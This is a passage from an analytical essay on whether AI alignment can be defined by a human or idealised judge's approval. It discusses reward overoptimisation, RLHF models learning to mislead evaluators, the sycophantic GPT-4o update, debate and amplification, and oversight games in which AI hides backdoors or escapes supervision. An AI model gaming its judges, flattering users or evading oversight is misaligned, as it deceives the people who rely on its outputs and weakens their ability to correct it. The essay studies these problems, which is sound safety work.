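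Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, so a better imitation of the judge helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters ended with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Within this narrow range of capability, Gao and colleagues found no sign that a more capable model exploits a fixed judge more.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore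 can't use their results to work out how many more ratings would postpone the decline.

### People as the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a model trained to win imitated human approval would also fool real people. For question answering, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct, using a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens and a model's answer with an argument for it. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

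The answer keys came from people who had worked without a time limit. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on human evaluations of similar answers, and the other was a general model trained on preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare models. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because they had found in a pilot study that the students relied on simple tests.

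| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. For a fair comparison, the researchers looked only at problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, and calculated the share of these wrong outputs that people approved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the students devised. The students spent slightly longer judging these programs than the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

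Guessing at random between two options gives an error rate of 50%. The evaluators were only slightly better than that before RLHF, and in one setting they were worse afterwards. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the result reflects time pressure more than the limits of understanding. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the evaluators' skill.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how the misleading models arose. They examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward setting with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose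 from 49% to 72% during training.

When the critics cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone do not explain the earlier fall. The critics also found that about a third of the programming prompts had lost text, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. The original researchers replied that human evaluators often have limited information in practice.

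The evaluators' errors still measure what people accept under time pressure, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF, with adequate information, makes models mislead people to this extent. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some independent evidence about the direction of the effect. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements became more frequent on one of the paper's benchmarks. The experiment measured ratings and language, but not whether anyone came to believe something false.

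### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows selection for approval in a product that, by the company's count, 500 million people used each week. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It still considers the clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

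None of the checks before launch specifically measured sycophancy. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it saw, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

OpenAI's account supports the premise that selection for approval favours what judges overrate, with two reservations. First, the account is cautiously worded, and the company has not published an experiment that separates the effect of users' clicks from the effects of the other changes. Second, people could recognise the flattery, and did so within days once they looked at the model's behaviour as a whole rather than rating one pleasant answer at a time.

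### Persuasion and correctness

A system could also win approval by changing the judge's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. In a later experiment, it moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

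Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters. The AI lost its advantage over them only when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that restriction and about 12 with it. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised more than three times as much as the canvassers. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

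Being persuaded is different from misjudging whether an answer is correct. A policy proposal has no answer key, and someone who changes her mind after hearing good evidence has made no mistake. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' impression that their partner had lied or made things up. The participants were in an online conversation and had not been asked to check facts, so a reviewer looking for errors might do better. Still, the study shows that a system can convince people without being accurate, so a judge's conviction is weak evidence that an output is right.

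### Outputs that people can still read

Some researchers who work closely with advanced models think that judging them will become difficult but isn't yet. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025 that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. Reviewers sometimes wanted AI help with long transcripts, but in his view only because there was so much to read. His colleague Jan Leike agreed in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, writing that "we can still read and understand their outputs" and calling this doing alignment "on easy mode".

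They are well placed to know, but they report impressions and give no error rate. These impressions are also about specialists reading model transcripts, who have advantages that the hurried evaluators lacked. Leike adds that Claude, Anthropic's own model, now does most of the transcript reading, so people may not have looked at an output even if they could understand it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried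 a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

These judges had the unusual advantage of having spent months on the same questions. Ordinary expert review is much less consistent. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the reviewers would have caught a subtle flaw in a good one. It also doesn't test how people judge a system that knows more than they do, because the reviewers knew more about these questions than the AI did. A run on one of the questions with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly, and the team has announced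 tests of newer models.

Hubinger and Leike's claim that outputs are still readable described what models had done in the months before they wrote, mostly in tasks that their readers knew well. Since then, specialists have accepted some of the work in the proofs that OpenAI released in the autumn of 2026, described in the previous section, without claiming to understand it fully. As of the end of 2026, the claim no longer fits all of mathematics, though it may still fit most of what people ask AI systems to do.

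### Which premises rest on measurement

The limits of people's judgment are well documented when they work quickly or check carelessly, but there is less evidence about judges who have hours to think, as in the premise. Referees with time and expertise did well on the mathematical problems and the two research papers, but experts who also had time failed on some of the longer proofs. Nobody knows how often careful judges err on work that difficult, because counting their errors would take someone who understood the work better than they did.

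When the judge is a model, researchers have repeatedly measured how selecting outputs by its ratings favors those it mistakenly rates highly. For human judges, the evidence is one disputed experiment and one product failure with several possible causes. I expect the effect is real in ordinary RLHF, but its size is unknown.

The premise that more outputs exceed what the judge can assess as systems improve has the least support from measurement. To test it, the same people would have to judge work on the same kinds of task from increasingly capable systems, and their judgments would have to be checked against an independent answer key. None of these studies did that, and the one that varied the size of the optimised model found no increase in exploitation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a trend: AI systems may make errors unlike the human errors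 that reviewers know how to find, and they produce so much work that reviewers will hurry. Both predictions are plausible and consistent with the unreadable proofs, but those proofs are a few cases from one subject.

So the claim that the gap between approval and true quality grows with capability is still an extrapolation. But the definition fails even if the gap doesn't grow. For example, people confidently accepted programs with silent defects.

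## Definitions that give the judge AI assistance

With help, an engineer who approved a bridge with a hidden weak joint might have found the joint. One way to repair approval-based definitions is therefore to give the judge help. A system then counts as aligned if a person with specified help approves of its output on every task. Researchers mostly study such help as a way to train or supervise systems, and a developer can use it that way without accepting the definition.

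The definition has to specify what help the judge gets, because some help makes her judgments worse. If the engineer's assistant is an AI system that also conceals weak joints, she may approve more bad bridges than she would alone. Requiring the assistant to be aligned would make the definition circular. The two main proposals avoid this circularity. Amplification gives her copies of herself, and debate gives her two systems that each gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

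### Amplification and HCH

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it into parts and passing the parts to helpers. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes described how a developer would train these helpers. First, the developer trains a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on larger tasks and hands pieces of them to that model. The developer trains a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. This second model in effect imitates a tree of people two levels deep, and each repetition of the process adds a level.

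Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Hugh can ask a machine questions, and it answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Because every helper is Hugh, the definition doesn't assume that an aligned AI system already exists. In 2016 Christiano thought HCH was the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but that it had plenty of problems.

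Suppose the town engineer has an hour to decide whether a composite bridge will carry forty-tonne lorries for a hundred years. That is too little time, so she asks one copy of herself how much force a lorry will put on the weakest joint, and another how much force that joint will withstand when it is a hundred years old. The first copy calculates 650 kilonewtons from the drawings. The second can't answer directly either, so she asks two copies of her own how strong the joint is when new and how much strength the composite loses in a century. One reads the test certificate and answers 900 kilonewtons. The other reads the ageing tests and answers 30%. The second copy works out that the joint will withstand 630 kilonewtons. The engineer now only has to compare 650 with 630, and she rejects the design.

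Working alone, the engineer might have approved the same drawings. But she would also have approved them with help if the copy who read the ageing tests had misread the loss as 20%, because the answer passed upward would have been 720 kilonewtons. And if nobody had thought to ask about ageing, the verdict would have been wrong even if every answer in the tree had been correct.

HCH also has a well-defined answer only if the questions get smaller at each level. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the chain never ends. If he repeats whatever the machine tells him, any answer is consistent with the definition. Limiting the number of levels solves this, but a tree with ten levels and ten questions per copy contains more than 1.1 billion copies of Hugh. Nobody could assemble that many people, so even the limited version is a standard that a trained model can only approximate.

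### What the assisted judge has to know

The help must give the judge whatever the system knows that bears on her verdict, much as Christiano already required of Hugh. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to state this condition exactly by saying that, for any computation $C$, such as an AI system, the assisted judge $A[C]$ should be better informed than $C$. The help may increase with the complexity of $C$, since no fixed judge could be better informed than every possible system.

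"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, because even a person who learns a true fact will revise some of her other estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead asks whose beliefs a third party would trust. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the third party's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_A$ for the assisted judge's and $\mathbb{E}_C$ for the system's. The judge's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

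$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_A[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)\big].$$

Suppose the assisted engineer expects the old joint to withstand 630 kilonewtons, while the system's choices make sense only if its estimate is 560. The engineer passes the test if someone who hears both figures would still expect 630. If the second figure would make that person expect less, the system may have information that the engineer lacks. Christiano calls a scheme universal if the assisted judge passes this test against every computation, under every reasonable way of working out what the computation "believes".

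This is a strict condition. Suppose a developer searches through millions of programs and finds one that predicts past test results well, but nobody can explain why it works. Its record is still a reason to trust its next prediction, so the assisted judge must take that prediction into account and be able to work out what it implies.

The condition also depends on who applies it. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from the point of view of someone who knows a relevant fact that Alice doesn't. Christiano hopes for a definition without this dependence, but he thinks finding one is a hard philosophical problem. He also doubts that HCH or debate would be universal if the people involved had to read arbitrary inputs, since some inputs would probably make them behave badly. Restricting the inputs might protect them, but they would lose any knowledge they can use only on longer or richer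 inputs.

### Debate and what it could decide

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They argue about that function, then about one line that calls a library, and finally about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

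Irving and colleagues use computational complexity theory to compare the problems a judge can decide with and without debate. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning her effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If she checks a single written answer, she can decide problems in NP, where every "yes" has a proof short enough for her to verify. If two optimal debaters argue in front of her, she can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

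A board game shows how debate gives the judge extra power. Two players make five moves each, with 20 options per move. A written proof that the first player can force a win would have to cover all 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of replies by the second player. In a debate, the system that claims a forced win plays the first player's moves and its opponent plays the second player's. If the claim is true, the claimant can win whatever the opponent does, and if it is false, the opponent can prevent the win. The judge only has to see who won one game of ten moves.

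The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misreads the final position. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that perfect play in the original scheme could require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even when the dishonest debater can use exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when a version that an AI system could follow is short.

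### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Debaters can avoid writing out the whole argument by splitting it into parts and examining only the part in dispute, as they did with the computer program. Barnes and Christiano found a serious problem with this approach in trials with human debaters and judges, which they reported in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

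Brown-Cohen and colleagues retell an example in which a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. She divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Her opponent knows that this is false, because a standard test quickly shows whether a number is prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time when the primes are large enough. The opponent has to challenge one range and will probably pick one that contains no factor. If he picks one that does, the dishonest debater can divide it into ten again. She doesn't know where the factors are either, so questioning her won't reveal them.

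For prime numbers the judge could run the test herself, but most questions have no such test. A system might defend a bridge design with a thousand plausible steps, and its opponent might be confident from experience with similar designs that one of the steps is wrong, without knowing which. The judge can't reject the argument just because the opponent says it contains an error somewhere, since a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. So she may approve a bad design even though she correctly judged every step she saw and the opponent was honest and did its best. Under the definition, the system that produced the design would then count as aligned.

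### Probabilities in place of a located flaw

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first debater (the prover) still divides its claim into subclaims. The second (the estimator) gives a probability that each subclaim is true, instead of looking for the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. If the prover named the right direction, it gets a larger reward the further off the estimator was.

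Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to pick one and will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Hiding a flaw therefore gives the prover almost no advantage, and the estimator can doubt the whole claim without finding the mistake.

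The main theorem has one part about honest provers and another about dishonest ones. Let $d$ be the number of times the argument divides. An honest prover can secure an expected payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any estimator, if two conditions hold for nearly all questions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each answer to a subclaim has a probability of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\delta$ of being wrong, however the errors are arranged. For dishonest provers no stability is needed. Against any prover there is an estimator, using a comparable amount of computation, that limits the prover's average payoff to

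$$\frac{P(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that the estimator can reduce by computing more. Since being wrong lowers the most that a prover can earn, a prover trained to maximise its payoff should give correct answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Here $\rho$ is 4, because many individual studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. By contrast, a claim that depends on all ten of its subclaims has $\rho = 10$, because an error in any of them makes the claim fail. The protocol rejects some correct arguments because they can't be divided in a stable way. This choice deliberately favours safety, but under the definition a system that gave such an argument would count as misaligned even though it was right.

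Training guarantees that the prover answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\varepsilon$, if the conditions on its arguments fail on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 2$, a guarantee of 95% requires them to hold on all but one question in 6,400. The estimator's workload also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so each step has to use few subclaims. The theorem shows that obfuscation need not defeat every form of debate, but it assumes that the person's answer in the last round is right. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof.

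### Experiments with assisted judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. For people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

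The gain is encouraging because debate had helped most reliably in earlier experiments when debaters could quote documents hidden from the judge, and these debaters had none. But the judges' initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. After the debate, they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

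The results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (which could be chance), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results matter for the definition because any practical version would probably use a model to imitate the assisted person.

A debater can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two AI systems. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side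 was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment probably overstates the danger, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the manipulation.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training signal on mathematics problems whose answers they could check. They trained a model using the verdicts of a weaker judge model. When the judge worked alone, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers.

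The model also played the critic during training, and in early runs it learned to win almost every debate by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. The researchers had to limit its criticisms to 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, exploitation of the judge is "probably the default result" of training with debate. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, although the solutions became more accurate. So adding an opponent doesn't by itself stop a system from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, because the opponent is under the same pressure to exploit them.

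All these tasks had an answer key, so the researchers could see when the help was working. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike wrote that his team at Anthropic had made little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, difficult ones without clear answers. Scalable oversight research had concentrated on these tasks for much of 2025. He didn't know why progress was so limited, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks his team had human labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason add little. If that is right, the lack of progress may be partly due to the available tests. But people most need a definition that doesn't depend on an answer key for hard fuzzy tasks.

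### When the system is much stronger than its judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much harder oversight becomes as the gap in capability grows. They had AI models of different strengths play each other in four games in which one side tried to get past the other's supervision. They rated the players on the chess Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. They then fitted lines relating the models' skill at each game to their general ability, and used these to predict how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

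| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other rates but barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The predictions also assume the best possible chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of five checks that each succeed 90% of the time would succeed only 59% of the time. As the gap widens further, success rates generally decline, towards 50% in debate.

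One finding in favour of debate is that, on most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at debating. A very persuasive system may therefore gain less than people fear. Engels and colleagues warn that these are simplified games in which models deceived because the researchers told them to. All the judges were models, and the figures come from fitted lines, so they show a rough trend but don't predict how often people would fail.

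### The smallest steps still need a judge

The answer to the changed-judge question is still "yes" for a fixed person and a fixed kind of help. When one copy of the engineer misread the ageing tests, the verdict on the bridge changed, though the bridge and the system that designed it did not. With assistance, the verdict still depends on the judge, but now through her answers to the smallest questions and the way she divides up the large one. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, Sam Bowman describes the hope that every answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something that a person fully understood.

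Being right about most small questions may not be enough. If a conclusion depends on 100 answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, all of them are correct only 37% of the time. A debate ends on just one question, but the debaters influence which one. Suppose the judge is an engineer who is right about 99% of small steps. She will be wrong about roughly ten in an argument of a thousand, and a dishonest debater who knows her weaknesses can challenge one of those ten and defeat a sound design. The debater is again selecting for the judge's errors, this time by influencing which question she answers.

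We can reasonably assume that the judge gets the smallest steps right when people have a measured record of accuracy on steps of that kind, such as looking up a library version or reading a test certificate. Her remaining mistakes must also be either too unpredictable for a debater to exploit or too few to change the conclusion, as in the example of the drug studies. And someone must have good grounds for thinking that the small questions together settle the large one. Software, accounting and much of engineering come close to meeting these conditions. The question of whether residents will use the new crossing does not, because an experienced planner may judge it well without being able to break her judgement into steps that a novice could check.

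Dependence on the judge is harmless for small questions about what the operator wants, such as the colour of the railings or whether the council would put up with a two-week road closure, provided the council understands what the closure involves.

A definition that gives the judge AI assistance must specify whether the help stays fixed or grows with the system. If it stays fixed, a sufficiently capable system will know things that the assisted judge doesn't, and the original argument against defining alignment by approval applies again. If it grows, as universality allows, each system needs the approval of a different judge, so calling two generations of a system "aligned" no longer ascribes the same property to both. Christiano's unlimited HCH avoids both problems by fixing the standard at the limit of all possible help. But nobody can consult that judge, so the definition relies on what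 a hypothetical person would say.

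## Definitions that appeal to an idealised judge

An idealised judge, such as unlimited HCH, is a hypothetical version of a person with more knowledge, time or reflection. Under these definitions, a system is aligned if such a judge would approve of what it does. For example, a system that designs a bridge with a hidden joint is misaligned if the town engineer approves the bridge but would have rejected it had she known about the joint.

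In the earlier notation, $J$ is the actual judge. Let $I$ be a procedure that idealises her, for instance by telling her every relevant fact. A system $A$ is then aligned when

$$I(J)(x, A(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every task } x \text{ in } T.$$

Two engineers who want the same things from a bridge but differ in skill become the same judge once the idealisation $I$ gives them the same knowledge and ability. The verdict therefore stays the same when only the actual judge's skill changes, which was not true of any earlier version of approval. But the definition now depends heavily on $I$, and philosophers were arguing about how to specify it long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

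### The ideal observer and the fully informed self

The philosopher Jason Kawall considers Roderick Firth's article *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) perhaps the best-known defence of the idea in ethics. For Firth, to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture everything vividly, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth leaves out moral facts because it would be circular to define "right" using an observer who already knew which acts were right. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, disputes the requirement that the observer be dispassionate, arguing that the ideal judge should be passionate because passion gives people a motive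 to act.

Peter Railton began with a narrower question, what is good for one particular person, and built an account of moral rightness on the answer. His *Moral Realism* (1986) defends the view that there are facts that make moral judgments true or false. As quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, he takes an actual person, A, and adds full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination to get an idealised version, A+. A's good is whatever A+ would want A to want. Railton's account is a closer model than Firth's for a system that serves a particular operator, because each person has their own A+, whereas Firth's observer is the same for everyone.

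Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Loeb (1995) describes as roughly the greatest possible criticism by facts and logic. In an example that Velleman (1988) retells in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles should ask whether he would prefer the new job after such therapy. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt's test requires only established facts, whereas Railton's requires full information. If a bridge's composite will crack after 80 years and nobody has yet established this, Brandt's judge might approve the design, but Railton's would know about the cracking and reject it.

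### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies idealisation to the question of what goal people should give a superintelligent AI system. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

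Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to all of humanity. The AI would model people's minds, work out how their wishes would change under certain improvements, and act where the improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky includes everyone because he thinks the programmers deserve no more say than anyone else.

| Clause | What the AI does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | Corrects factual beliefs | Fred switches to box B |
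| "Thought faster" | Adds thinking time and ability | After another week's thought, someone finds a much simpler way to reach a banana |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Takes account of the desires people reject in themselves | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing |
| "Had grown up farther together" | Includes people's influence on each other | Nobody reflects alone in a padded cell |
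| Wishes converge | Leaves options open where people's future choices are unpredictable | Humanity has not yet made some of its decisions |
| Wishes cohere | Weighs wishes by strength and clarity as well as number | A strong, clear wish of 10% may counter a weak, confused one of 60% |
| Extrapolated and interpreted "as we wish" | Leaves out desires people would not want counted, and can rewrite the procedure | The AI asks whether Fred wants a desire included before it asks what Fred wants |

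Three quantities measure how much the AI can trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the matter pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky would also give people's unimaginably distant selves more power to forbid things than to require them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can grasp. He thinks that is probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but may not be one to fill people's lives with cheesecake. He later moved such rules out of the starting procedure, because a compromise that programmers build in at the start is hard to remove.

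CEV is only a starting point, meant first to find out what procedure people would want in its place. That procedure might not involve extrapolation at all. Yudkowsky described parts of the essay as obsolete within two days of writing it, and said he might scrap the whole idea.

### A goal defined by a computation that nobody runs

CEV describes in words what the AI should work out. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write down such a goal precisely. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, as EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains. Christiano's version has four steps:

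1. Take detailed brain-imaging data from one person, and define $H$ as the mathematical model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data.
2. Describe an environment in which $H$ has unlimited computing power and can reflect for centuries.
3. Let $U$ be whatever this process finally outputs as the measure of how well things have gone.
4. Give the AI the goal of making $U$ as large as possible.

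*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to compute. The AI can reason about the simulation's likely result instead of running it, just as people can predict that a thoughtful person would still oppose torture after a century of reflection. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to AI control, but he knew of no earlier precise goal that avoided obviously terrible consequences.

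An exact definition may be useless to the system that has to follow it. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter imagines replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition of $U$ would be just as exact, because an unlimited search could still recover the data. But an AI that couldn't recover the data couldn't infer from the definition alone that torture is bad.

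### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Similarly, an ideal judge might approve of conduct because it is right, or the conduct might be right because she would approve of it.

If the ideal engineer only detects what is right, the definition doesn't depend on her. The joint is too weak to carry forty-tonne lorries for a century whether or not anyone considers it, and she rejects the design for that reason. The council could remove her from the definition and write "the bridge carries forty-tonne lorries for a century" instead. She would then be a perfect test that nobody can run. Defining "aligned" would likewise require stating the standard that the ideal judge applies.

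If an idealised judge's approval is what makes conduct right, a definition of right conduct can't leave her out. In the same way, green is the right colour for a council's railings only because the council would choose it after seeing the samples. Firth's theory is of this kind, and so is "idealizing subjectivism", which Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, examines in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He defines it as the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, if and only if, *and because*, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after idealisation. Without "because", someone who believes that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes could also accept the definition, on the grounds that full information would reveal those values.

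An ideal judge's approval can be evidence that a decision meets an independent standard, or it can be the standard itself. Many real decisions involve both. Suppose a council can build a low bridge whose approach road covers a riverside meadow, or spend £4 million more on a high bridge that spares it. An ideal judge would detect how often the river floods, but how much the meadow matters may have no answer apart from what people would care about on reflection. The objections below are more serious when the judge's approval is the standard, because a flawed idealisation then gives "aligned" the wrong meaning, whereas an independent standard could be used to correct it.

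### How idealising a person changes the facts

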